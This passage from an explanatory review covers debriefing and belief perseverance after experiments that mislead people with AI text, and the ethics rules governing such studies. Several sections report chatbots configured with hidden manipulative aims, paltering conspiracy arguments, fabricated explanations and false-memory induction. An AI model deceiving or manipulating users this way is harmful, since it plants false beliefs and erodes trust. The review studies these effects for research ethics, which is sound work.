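# Debriefing and belief perseverance in experiments that expose people to deceptive AI text

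## What does debriefing have to undo when a study misleads people?

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants after a study what its purpose was, what deception it used, if any, and what is true. Debriefing matters most after studies that use deception, which means deliberately giving participants false or misleading information, or hiding a study's purpose in a way that misleads them. Psychologists have long run such studies on memory and social behaviour. Researchers now also run them on text from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out how far that text can lead people into false beliefs. Participants rate their beliefs before and after reading an AI answer or chatting with an assistant that the researchers have set up to mislead them. The researchers must then correct the false information, but a correction can leave part of the false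 belief in place.

### Why researchers mislead people at all

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the AI system. Counting the false sentences in an AI answer would need no participants and harm nobody, but it would not show whether anyone was deceived, because readers can disbelieve a false sentence or be misled by a true one.

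In an invented example, a town has installed a new water filter that passed its inspection. A reader who knows nothing about the filter puts the chance that it failed at 50%. An AI answer falsely says that it failed, and the reader raises the estimate to 80%.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for this called belief misalignment. It is how much further the listener's belief is from the truth after a conversation than before it, divided by the number of turns the speaker took. The filter did not fail, so the truth is 0, and one answer that moves belief from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.3. An honest answer that moved belief from 0.5 to 0.2 would score −0.3, but the score would be the same for both answers under a measure of belief change alone. Twenty people rated 60 AI-written dialogues for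 deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment and at 0.609 with a count of falsehoods (1 would be perfect agreement). This supports the definition, but the listener in those dialogues was an LLM and the raters were onlookers, so the result is little evidence of how far a real reader's belief would move.

Finding out how far a conversation has shifted someone's beliefs still requires human participants. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 participants seek everyday advice from a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive, such as steering them towards risky investments. The team then scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for measuring manipulation, but the scores did not track how far beliefs had moved. LLMs that predicted the shift directly did better, with correlations of about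 0.3 to 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the shift.

Researchers also cannot simply reveal the deception during the experiment, because precise warnings would change what it measures. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave 488 people a similar chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For about half of them, the interface began flagging manipulative passages and naming the motive behind them after the third reply. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without the flags and 3.3 points with them.

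A vaguer warning seems to do less damage. In the consent form for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that the study needed some deception and promised a full debriefing. An assistant that had consistently given wrong advice still persuaded participants 48% of the time when they got no feedback on their answers. The study had no unwarned group, so it is unclear whether the warning lowered that figure. In *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022) argue that studying misinformation typically requires exposing people to it, but they recommend using fictional or low-risk material wherever the research question allows.

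### Four kinds of deception

The simplest kind of deception is false content, as in the water-filter case. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early LLM, write explanations of why false statements were true and true ones false. They showed 1,192 people 20 statements each, with AI feedback that was wrong about half the time. Dehoaxing is the part of debriefing meant to remove the false beliefs a study induced. Here it is clear which beliefs to correct, and the researchers can go through the false answers one by one and give the facts.

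Debriefings need to have the facts right. Danry and colleagues give an example trivia item stating that the black box in a plane is black. They list the statement as true and class the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. A debriefing written from that answer key would itself have misinformed participants.

Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. The AI answer about the filter might correctly report that the filter did not pass an inspection in June, but leave out that the inspector postponed the visit to July. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion the claims add up to. They told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, and it still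 raised belief by 4.55 points out of 100, although about 6% of its claims were false. When a text palters, there is no false sentence to retract in the debriefing, so the researchers have to supply what the text left out and contradict a conclusion it may never have stated.

In studies that hide authorship, researchers pass off AI text as human or human text as AI. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style with 556 readers, some readers saw no author label, some saw the correct one and some saw a false one. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), researchers told participants that every answer and explanation came from AI, though people had supplied some of them, so that views about AI would not affect the ratings. The text itself may be entirely accurate, and one sentence can correct the false belief about who wrote it. People's reactions to that correction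 are less predictable. When the researchers in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) revealed that AI had generated the stories participants had read, reactions ranged from indifference to strong concern.

Lastly, some researchers conceal what the study is for or what they have instructed the chatbot to do. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond when AI refuses a question, researchers first told participants that they would be judging the accuracy of AI text. In the debriefing, the researchers admitted the deception and said they had prepared the AI's responses in advance. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), the researchers withheld the conversational strategies of a chatbot named Day and revealed them in stages during an interview. They wanted to record what people thought had been steering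 the conversation before the answer could affect their recollections, so part of the debriefing was also data collection.

Studies often mislead people in more than one way. For example, studies of chatbots with hidden incentives combine a concealed aim with slanted content, and correcting one does not correct the other. A participant who learns that the chatbot had a hidden aim still does not know which of its statements were wrong.

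### What the deception can leave behind

Researchers usually measure the after-effect as belief in the false claim. Danry and colleagues used a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). A bare wrong verdict from the AI raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a made-up explanation moved these ratings a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions. The feedback did more damage to belief in true headlines, and a debriefing that only urges scepticism could make that damage worse. At the end, the researchers told participants that all the feedback was AI-generated and that "Some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive", but did not identify which feedback that was.

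People may also draw further conclusions from a false claim. A reader who thinks that the filter failed may decide that the tap water is unsafe or that the town's engineers are careless, and a correction about the inspection may not change either belief. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found some spread of this kind to conspiracy theories that the chatbot had never mentioned.

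Participants can also come away remembering something that never happened. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent film of a real armed robbery, under a cover story about how people view crime footage. Some then answered 25 questions from an "AI police chatbot". Five of the questions contained a false detail, such as the robbers arriving by car when they had come on foot. If the participant went along with the detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated on it. These people remembered an average of 1.82 of the five false details (36.4%), compared with 0.54 among people who had no interview. A week later their average was almost unchanged at 1.84, while the comparison group's had risen to 1.02.

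False memories are hard to correct because a person can accept that something, such as a car, was never there and still picture it. Greene and colleagues note that in earlier work, false memories induced in experiments often persisted after debriefing.

Misleading people in a study can raise or lower their trust in AI. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, people reported more trust in generative AI after a chatbot had argued them towards a conspiracy theory. Smith and colleagues measured general attitudes to AI assistants at the start of their study and again once people knew about the manipulation. Trust had fallen, with or without the flags, but the design cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of learning about the manipulation. It is also hard to say whether losing trust harms people. They may be better off if they double-check chatbots from then on,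 but not if they dismiss good advice.

Misleading people may also damage their trust in researchers. Um (2024) argues in *Honesty in Human Subject Research* that people who think researchers are dishonest will be less willing to take part in studies, and Greene and colleagues worry about damage to the public's view of science. Neither claim is supported by measurements.

Debriefing also has to address what people do after the study. Greene and colleagues name voting and healthcare decisions as the serious cases, and add that participants may pass a catchy falsehood on to others, whom no debriefing will reach. They also caution against overstating the danger, since the link between a single exposure and behaviour is unclear. In the study by Smith and colleagues, ratings of the advice, which included plans to act on it, dropped once participants learned of the hidden objective. But the researchers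 did not repeat the belief rating then, so we don't know how much of the 15-point shift remained when participants left.

### The jobs of debriefing

Sommers and Miller, quoted by Um, list four purposes of debriefing: to dehoax participants, relieve any distress, justify the deception to them, and let them withdraw their data. Professional codes and the ethics boards that must review studies on people require some of this. Greene and colleagues add that debriefing can teach participants something about research. Researchers can also use it to check whether people engaged with the experiment as intended and whether the correction worked.

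How much each part of debriefing matters depends on the deception. Someone who wrongly thought a person wrote a story needs little dehoaxing but may want a lot of justification for the deception. A reader left with a false belief about drinking water needs the correct facts first.

Um argues that participants cannot consent to a deception after it has happened, and that withdrawing their data does not give them back the chance to decline. That seems right, even if debriefing immediately corrects every false belief. Whether it does correct them is a question for experiments. Greene and colleagues cite a 1977 warning by Tesch that dehoaxing assumes "magical undoing", the idea that telling people the truth restores them to where they were.

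One way debriefing can fail is through belief perseverance, psychologists' term for keeping a belief after learning that the evidence behind it was worthless. For example, a reader might accept that the AI answer was fiction but still think that the filter probably failed.

In the continued influence effect, retracted information still affects the memory and reasoning of people who know it was retracted. For example, the same reader still thinks of the filter when they hear that a neighbour has stomach trouble.

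### What a full correction would have to achieve

How far the reader's 80% belief that the filter failed should fall depends on what the debriefing says. If the researchers say only that the AI answer was made up, the reader has no evidence either way and should return to 50%. If they add that the filter passed its inspection, the belief should drop close to zero.

In both cases, the misled group is compared with a never-exposed control group, whose members are randomly assigned not to see the deceptive material. The residual effect is the difference in belief that remains between the two groups after debriefing. Suppose belief stands at 50% in the control group, and the deceptive answer raises it to 80% in the misled group. If the bare retraction then lowers it to 60%, the residual effect is 10 points, a third of the 30 that the answer added.

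The fuller debriefing can leave a residual effect of the same size that is easy to miss. Suppose misled readers' belief in the claim falls from 80% to 15%, while belief among people who never saw the false answer falls to 5% when they learn that the filter passed. The deception still raises misled readers' belief by 10 percentage points, even though they now believe the claim less than they did at the start.

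A correction can also go too far. Readers who drop to 40% after hearing only that the answer was made up have overcorrected, because a made-up answer is no evidence that the filter works. Readers also overcorrect if they begin to doubt something true in the same answer, such as the fact that the town has a new filter.

Debriefing should undo the reader's suspicion of the engineers as well as their belief in the percentage. If they bought bottled water because of the AI's answer, it should undo that too. The reader can remember what the AI said, as long as they no longer treat it as a reason to believe or do anything.

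## What do ethics boards and professional codes require?

Ethics boards and professional codes generally require researchers to justify deception before a study and explain it to participants afterwards. None of the main rules requires evidence that participants stopped believing the false information.

### The American rules

The American rules rest on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Under its principle of beneficence, researchers should do no harm, and should maximize a study's possible benefits and minimize its possible harms. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information from participants only if this was truly necessary, any undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was an adequate plan for debriefing "when appropriate".

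The Common Rule turns these principles into regulation. Its current text is *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate, so a study that an AI company funds itself may fall outside it.

A covered study needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American name for an ethics board, unless it is exempt. The board has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. It must find that the risks to participants are as small as sound design allows, and reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It should not consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. In a chatbot study, the board would therefore weigh the harm of leaving a participant misinformed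 about tap water, but not the chance that someone later uses the findings to build a more manipulative chatbot.

Researchers must normally explain the purpose of a study before people agree to take part. If the deception makes that impossible, the board has to waive or alter the consent process. Under section 46.116(f), it must find and document that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
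- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the change;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in any other form;
- the change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive "additional pertinent information after participation", whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the expected harm is no more likely or severe than the harm people face in daily life or a routine examination. This standard is hard to apply to AI text because people already come across false AI answers in daily life. But a study that always gives participants a false medical answer makes harm more likely than ordinary chatbot use does, even if the answer is no worse than one a chatbot might give.

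The last condition is the closest the consent rules come to requiring a debriefing. It requires researchers to give people information, but not to change their beliefs.

### Authorised deception

Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of these requirements. Section 46.104(d)(3) covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.

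A deceptive study qualifies only if participants authorise the deception. Legally, they do this by agreeing to take part after being told that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research", but they don't have to be told what the deception is. A covert experiment, such as the one in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on Reddit, could not qualify because the participants did not know they were in a study.

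The wording fits some AI studies better than others. Researchers who present a rigged chatbot as an ordinary assistant mislead people about the nature of the research. If they only ask people to read and rate answers, however, a false answer about a water filter misleads people about the filter but arguably not about the research.

A federal advisory committee on research protections left this question open in its recommendations on how to interpret the exemption, which the US Department of Health and Human Services published (HHS, 2017). In one of the committee's examples, students try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution. The committee considered the study exempt but did not discuss whether the puzzle was deceptive.

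The committee's other examples are clearer. A study of tipping policies could be exempt if the restaurant customers taking part knew that some aspects would be revealed only at the end. A study using a simulated dating app that rejected every student could not be exempt, even though the students knew that the researchers were withholding information. The committee expected many of them to feel ashamed or humiliated by both the rejection and the debriefing.

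### One study, three routes through review

Suppose researchers at a federally funded university want to show 600 adults AI answers about a water filter in an invented town. Half of the answers falsely say that the filter failed its inspection.

The exemption is the least demanding option. The consent form would warn people that the study may mislead them about its nature or purpose. The task takes 15 minutes, and the researchers record no names. On the committee's reading, only the intervention has to be brief, lasting no more than a few hours on a single day, so the researchers could ask about the filter again a week later. A study in which a chatbot argued with people over several days would not qualify.

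This route also imposes the weakest duty to debrief. The exemption does not require researchers to give people information afterwards, and the committee advised them only to "consider debriefing after the intervention, as appropriate".

If the researchers want to leave out the warning because they fear it would make people read the answers more suspiciously, they need the board to approve a change to the consent process. A minimal-risk study of a type on a federal list can go through expedited review, in which the chair or one or more experienced reviewers decide without a meeting. They can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

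Universities add their own requirements. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, guidance from Brigham Young University's board, requires researchers to justify the deception, show that the alternatives are inadequate, give a timeline for the debriefing, and respond to any distress. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* expects "a complete debriefing" whenever possible, which sounds stricter than the federal "whenever appropriate".

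If the false answers told people that they could safely double their dose of a real medicine, an expedited reviewer would probably judge the study to be more than minimal risk and send it to the full board. A majority of members, including a nonscientist, must attend, and a majority of those present must approve. But the full board cannot waive or alter consent for a study above minimal risk either. The researchers would have to reduce the risk, perhaps by making the medicine fictional, or tell people the study's real purpose beforehand.

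### The professional codes

Psychologists have further duties under the American Psychological Association's (APA) *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). The APA can discipline members who break the code, and licensing boards and other bodies can also adopt it. A computer scientist at an AI company may be bound by neither this code nor the Common Rule.

The APA's Standard 8.07 allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data, which the Common Rule does not require when a board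 alters consent.

If data collection lasts three months, someone misled on the first day might not learn the truth until the final deadline, three months later.

Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing in general, requires psychologists to promptly offer information about the study and take "reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions" that they know participants have. They may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. For example, testing whether false memories last a week, as Chan and colleagues did, is a scientific reason to wait. Standard 8.07 has no such exception, so read literally, the two standards let psychologists hold back other information for longer than the fact of the deception.

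Like the Common Rule, Canada's policy for publicly funded research, the Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2), limits altered consent to minimal-risk studies. But it explicitly requires debriefing whenever this is possible, practicable and appropriate. Under the same conditions, participants must be able to refuse consent afterwards and ask the researchers to remove their data.

The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* warns that explaining a study to participants may not remove every harmful after-effect. For example, researchers who have made people sad should cheer them up before they leave. The code does not give a similar remedy for false beliefs that survive correction.

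### Does anyone have to check that the correction worked?

None of these rules sets a test that a debriefing has to pass. The APA standard requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct only the misconceptions they know about. A team that never asks participants about the filter again will not find out that some of them still distrust it.

An earlier APA principle was stricter about delayed or withheld debriefing. The 1982 wording, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, required the investigator in such cases to monitor the research and "ensure that there are no damaging consequences for the participant". The present code requires only reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm.

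The Common Rule requires some judgement about outcomes. A board that alters consent must document that the change will not adversely affect participants' welfare, and an exempt study must be unlikely to cause significant lasting harm. When researchers plant a false belief about health, both judgements may depend on whether the debriefing corrects it. But the rule does not specify what evidence is needed, so a board can accept a debriefing script without evidence that it works. A board can also require changes to a study, so it could make testing the debriefing a condition of approval.

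Debriefing scripts tend not to check whether participants still believe what the experiment falsely told them. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* is unusually thorough. The researcher probes for suspicions, reveals the deception gradually and assures participants that believing the cover story was no sign of gullibility. At the end, the researcher checks that all questions have been answered and that the person feels at least as "okay" as on arrival. A participant could pass both checks and still think that the filter failed.

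Some researchers want a higher standard. In *Conducting ethical misinformation research*, Murphy and Greene (2023) call effective debriefing an "essential requirement". Greene and colleagues recommend testing whether participants understood the deception, for instance with a multiple-choice question. This would catch people who skipped the debriefing, though someone can give the right answer without believing it.

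### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the offices that interpret the rules have changed more than the rules themselves. HHS's *SACHRP Committee* states that the department shut down its advisory committee on human research protections on 31 March 2025. The committee's recent work had included guidance on using AI in research with people, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the federal office that oversees ethics boards has also shrunk to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. Boards can therefore expect less federal help with questions such as whether a false AI answer counts as deception about "the nature of the research".

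The Common Rule may change. In September 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS had given notice of a forthcoming rule. HHS argues that the current framework is out of step with modern research. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026) predicts that the rule will let more studies bypass ethics boards. Both pieces come from newsletters hostile to the administration, and it is unclear what the change would mean for deceptive studies. The eCFR text of June 2026 contained the provisions on consent and exemption described above.

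The APA's December 2024 draft revision of its code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would require psychologists to correct misconceptions that participants "express about the research". This is stricter than requiring reasonable steps, but it covers fewer misconceptions. Participants who still believe a false AI answer have no reason to mention it, and their mistake is about the world, not the research.

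The draft also makes psychologists responsible for the scientific accuracy of AI materials they generate or use. Read literally, this rule would count against a study whose AI answers are deliberately false, although the draft still permits deception. A sentence exempting disclosed experimental falsehoods would resolve the conflict.

The public comment period on APA's draft ethics code ended in March 2025. Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported comments from 66 groups and expected a further draft after a review lasting into late 2025 or early 2026. *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for APA's August 2026 convention, lists a session on the revision and its current draft, so the 2017 code was still in force at that point.

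### What researchers do in practice

Greene and colleagues measured how often researchers report debriefing. They searched three databases in July 2021, screened 5,699 records, and kept 346 papers published since 2016 in which researchers had exposed people to misinformation that could affect real-world beliefs. They left out studies of eyewitness memory and studies that used purely hypothetical claims.

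Only 27% of the papers reported any debriefing, and 23% reported one that addressed the specific false claims. One paper reported measuring whether the debriefing had worked, and one reported asking for consent again afterwards. The debriefing rate was higher among psychology papers, but still only 41%.

A paper may not mention a debriefing that took place, so the team contacted 281 corresponding authors, of whom 87 replied, covering 97 papers. The papers reported debriefing in 37.5% of cases, but the authors said they had done it in 73%. Most of the difference came from general notices that some content was false, which authors had rarely thought worth mentioning. Few said they had measured whether the debriefing worked (4%) or asked for consent again (7%).

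The true rate of debriefing is uncertain. The authors who replied had reported debriefing in their papers more often than the field as a whole, so they were probably more careful than average. If we accept their replies and count only published reports for everyone else, about 37% of the 346 papers involved debriefing. The real figure could be much higher, but missing reports can't explain such a wide gap in testing.

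Some papers without a debriefing did not break a rule. About 40% of the papers were survey-style studies that asked people whether they agreed with a list of myths. Such questions are not necessarily deceptive, and some authors told Greene and colleagues that they did not think they had exposed anyone to misinformation. Greene and colleagues still recommend a correction, because a claim may gain credibility from appearing in a university's survey.

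The team's other recommendations deal with practical problems that the codes barely mention. Online participants may read the false answer and close the page before the debriefing, so researchers should provide an exit button that leads to it or send everyone a link later. If each person sees a random selection of claims, the debriefing should list only those claims, because correcting claims people never saw can confuse them and make them distrust the other corrections.

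The review covers papers up to 2021, before most of the research on chatbots, so it doesn't show whether researchers who study deceptive AI text handle these duties any better than the misinformation researchers whose work was reviewed.

### Is the deception justified in the first place?

Researchers defend deception partly because people behave differently when they know what a study is testing. The Hamilton College script explains to participants that some people try to help prove the hypothesis, some try to disprove it and others try to look good. People also often act differently from how they say they would. Smith and colleagues found the same difficulty in research on AI text when they flagged a chatbot's manipulation.

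This shows at most that some questions require deception. Defenders of deception must also show that the answers are worth having and that participants come to little harm. Greene and colleagues offer limited support for the point about harm, since people often see misleading claims in the media anyway and don't necessarily believe them.

Um objects that even a harmless deception can wrong someone, because people have a right not to be deceived and violating it is disrespectful whatever the consequences. On this view, debriefing cannot supply consent afterwards, just as returning stolen money does not turn the theft into a loan. Payment does not help either, and Um doubts that researchers can sincerely apologise for something they planned and would do again.

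Um accepts that the right can give way to more important considerations, such as an urgent medical discovery, so deceptive research is not always wrong. The value of each study therefore matters more. If a team could learn the same thing by showing people openly labelled AI errors, even a flawless debriefing would not excuse the deception.

One compromise is to deceive people only about things that would not affect their willingness to take part, a condition that Um attributes to Wendler and Miller. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes a way to check this in advance, which is to give a separate group a full account of the study, including the deception, and ask whether they would join. If more than perhaps 5% refuse, the researchers should reconsider.

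Um replies that a reasonable prediction about most people does not address the objection of a participant who would have refused. Even if only 4% would have refused, a study of 1,000 people would deceive about 40 of them against their wishes. Authorised deception handles this better, because people who object to any deception can decline. It does not fully solve the problem, since someone might accept a false story about a water filter but not false advice about a medicine.

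Experimental economists generally do not allow deception, and their journals commonly refuse studies that use it. Researchers can usually leave things out, as long as what they tell participants is true. The main concern is that deception makes the participant pool distrust researchers. An economic experiment depends on people believing the instructions, especially about how their choices affect their pay. If they expect researchers to lie, they respond to what they think is really going on, and the experimenter loses control of the study.

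Debriefing does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because the more clearly participants understand that one team deceived them, the more reason they have to doubt the next. Greene and colleagues, citing work on deception by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the economist Andreas Ortmann, recommend explaining the benefits of the research so that people do not think badly of science. That may reduce resentment, but participants can still expect to be deceived again. On online platforms, where the same people join many studies, this distrust also affects researchers who have never misled anyone.

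## Do false impressions survive once people learn the evidence was invented?

Psychologists relied on debriefing before they had much evidence that it worked. In 1964, Diana Baumrind argued that Stanley Milgram had probably seriously harmed the people in his obedience study, who thought they were giving someone electric shocks. Milgram replied that he had debriefed them. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) traces psychologists' use of the word "debriefing" to this reply.

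Walster, Berscheid, Abrahams and Aronson wrote in 1967 that most experimenters were convinced a thorough debriefing would succeed in "returning the subject to his preexperimental state". The four researchers' own results did not support this belief. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) conclude from this and other early work that standard debriefings generally do not fully remove the deception's effects.

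One possible reason false impressions survive is that people who have just learned that an experimenter lied to them may suspect another trick, an explanation Greenspan and Loftus take from Holmes (1976). Someone who doesn't believe the debriefing has good reason to keep the false belief. Belief perseverance is more puzzling because people accept the debriefing and keep the belief anyway.

### The suicide-note experiments

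Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, chose a task that participants would not have done before. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a measure of social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers then told each participant that she had done better than the average student, worse, or about the same. They had picked these results at random beforehand, so the feedback was unrelated to her actual performance.

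Participants then rated their ability at the task and how well they expected to do in future. Some did this without any debriefing. Others first received an outcome debriefing, which explained that the feedback was random and decided in advance. A process debriefing also explained how a false impression can outlast its evidence.

Because the feedback was random, participants told they had succeeded should have been, on average, no better at judging suicide notes than those told they had failed. If the two groups still rated themselves differently after the debriefing, the invented feedback was the likely cause.

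Substantial false impressions survived the outcome debriefing in both experiments, the first with 60 female high-school students and the second with 144 female undergraduates. Participants understood and accepted that the feedback meant nothing, but those told they had succeeded still thought more highly of their ability than those told they had failed.

In the second experiment, observers watched the participants receive their feedback and overheard the debriefing. The observers' impressions of the participants' ability also survived the debriefing. Wounded pride can't easily explain this, because nobody had judged the observers.

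Process debriefing generally removed participants' false impressions of themselves. In their summary, Ross and colleagues do not report the same success for observers, so it is safer to treat the method as a remedy for false impressions of oneself than for false beliefs in general. Process debriefing also tells people what the researchers would regard as a mistake, so some participants may have reported a change of mind to avoid looking foolish.

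### Did people still trust the test?

In an outcome debriefing, participants learn that the score was invented, but not that the test was worthless. A participant could reasonably still think that sorting suicide notes measures social perceptiveness and that she has a real score nobody has told her.

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007), quoted by Miketta, suspected that outcome debriefing failed because people wonder about their real score and may use the fake one "as an anchor". For example, one person might be told that she got 90% and another that she got 30%. After learning that both figures were random, the first might guess that she really got 75% and the second might guess 45%. Both accept the debriefing, but it didn't tell them their real scores, so each starts from the only number she has.

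McFarland and colleagues wrote a revised outcome debriefing that told participants both that the feedback was false and that the test was invalid and measured no underlying ability. They compared it with the two older forms, outcome and process debriefing, in a replication of the suicide-note study. As in 1975, outcome debriefing failed and process debriefing did better. The revised version did better still, and it was the only one that stopped people from brooding about the test after the study. The researchers thought it might also demand less of people, since they don't have to watch for a bias and correct it.

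This result suggests that some of the perseverance in the 1975 experiments came from an incomplete debriefing. The incomplete debriefing probably doesn't explain all of the perseverance, because a random number is still a bad starting point for a guess, and process debriefing helped people without telling them that the test was invalid.

Participants in a study of AI text also don't learn the true answer if researchers tell them only that the AI's answer about the water filter was made up. If the town is real, the researchers have to give the inspection result, but if it is fictional, they can just say so.

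### Feedback that hurts

The ability to judge suicide notes matters little to most people's self-image, so Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, tested debriefing after false feedback about intelligence, attractiveness and likeability. Miketta's thesis describes the first five of their six experiments, which used the revised outcome debriefing.

In the first, students took what they thought was an intelligence test that predicted academic success. It had 12 word puzzles, chosen because hardly anyone could solve them. The experimenter marked the answers with a red pen, acted surprised at how few were right, and left the student with a fake journal article that gave the average score as 7.2. The students had solved 1.25 puzzles on average. A comparison group tried easier puzzles, supposedly to help the researchers test them, and received no feedback.

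In the second experiment, students recorded a video for a study of online dating and received ratings from two fictitious participants. The ratings, on qualities such as intelligence, likeability and attractiveness, averaged 1.9 out of 7 for half of the students and 6.3 for the other half.

Some students read the debriefing before filling in the questionnaires and others read it afterwards. The fourth and fifth experiments repeated the two deceptions with more students. The table gives the gap in average ratings between students who received bad feedback and the comparison group, both without a debriefing and after a written one. Self-perception is the closest of the three measures to a false belief, because students compared themselves with the average student on the qualities the feedback had criticized.

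| Experiment | Self-perception (1–7) | Mood (1–5) | Self-esteem (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake intelligence test, 89 students | 0.56 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| 2. Fake dating ratings, 81 students | 0.48 → 0.32 | 1.03 → 0.37 | 0.41 → 0.40 |
| 4. Fake dating ratings, 144 students | 0.43 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
| 5. Fake intelligence test, 123 students | no clear effect of feedback | 0.49 → 0.33 | 0.49 → 0.10 |

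In the first experiment, the debriefing made no visible difference. However, the students with low ratings really had failed nearly all their puzzles, while the comparison group had solved about nine out of 12. The debriefing explained that the puzzles were very difficult, but some students may still have drawn conclusions from their experience of failing rather than from the invented average.

The dating experiments avoid this problem because nobody had really rated the students. The debriefing also looks more effective in these experiments than Miketta suggests. In the fourth experiment, debriefing reduced the gap in self-perception from 0.43 to 0.07. Miketta counts it as ineffective because the ratings of debriefed and undebriefed students did not differ significantly. But with only about 29 students in each group, a real improvement could easily fail to reach significance.

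The comparison groups also make the debriefing harder to judge. In the dating experiments, they were students who had received glowing ratings, so false praise accounts for part of each gap. In the second experiment, average mood after the debriefing was higher among the criticised students (3.33 instead of 3.00) and lower among the praised ones (3.70 instead of 4.03). In the fourth, the researchers did not debrief the praised students until after the questionnaires. If those students were still enjoying the praise, the remaining gap makes the debriefing look less effective than it was. A control group that received no false ratings would have shown how much of the gap came from the praise.

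Miketta pooled the four experiments in the table. Without a debriefing, bad feedback lowered well-being by 0.65 standard deviations. Students who had read the debriefing were still 0.55 below the undebriefed comparison group. In a separate comparison, debriefed students scored 0.22 higher than undebriefed ones (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.42), so the debriefing probably helped a little. But these figures combine mood and self-esteem with self-perception, so they don't show how much of the false belief remained.

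The third experiment tested whether the false dating ratings affected how students judged other people. Students read short stories about someone behaving in an unpleasant but ambiguous way, and rated how likely various motives were on a scale from 0 to 3. Without a debriefing, students who had received bad ratings rated hostile motives at 0.91, compared with 0.70 among praised students. With a debriefing, the figures were 0.98 and 0.73. The bad ratings had apparently made students more suspicious of people in general, and the debriefing did not change that. However, students with bad ratings did not behave more aggressively when the researchers asked them to pour hot sauce for a stranger to drink.

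Miketta also tried to strengthen the debriefing. In the fourth and fifth experiments, some students heard it from a trained experimenter and could ask questions, while others read it and then wrote for eight minutes about times when they had helped people. Both versions partly restored mood after the dating ratings, but neither had a clear effect after the intelligence test. In the sixth experiment, a long personal debriefing worked best. Miketta and Friese concluded that every version helped, but only partially.

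### Two weeks later

In follow-up surveys, Miketta and Friese found emotional after-effects that lasted two weeks or more. This is a serious finding about harm to participants, but it is less informative about false beliefs. The researchers had already debriefed everyone, as they had to, so they could not tell how much worse people would have felt without debriefing.

The survey questions also make it hard to tell whether false impressions survived. In three of the experiments in the thesis, students reported how they felt about the feedback, the study and the experimenter. Students who had received bad feedback liked the experimenter less a day or two later, but they had good reason to, because they now knew that this person had deliberately made them feel stupid or unattractive. Even a debriefing that completely convinced students the feedback was false would leave that resentment in place,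 and might even cause it.

The follow-up to the second experiment came closer to measuring an effect on self-image. Students reported how often they had thought about the feedback and about whether others found them attractive. A median of about 12 hours after leaving the laboratory, the criticised students scored 3.03 out of 5 on these and similar questions, compared with 2.49 for the praised students. But the criticised students could have kept thinking about the feedback without believing it.

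### A ball game with nobody else in it

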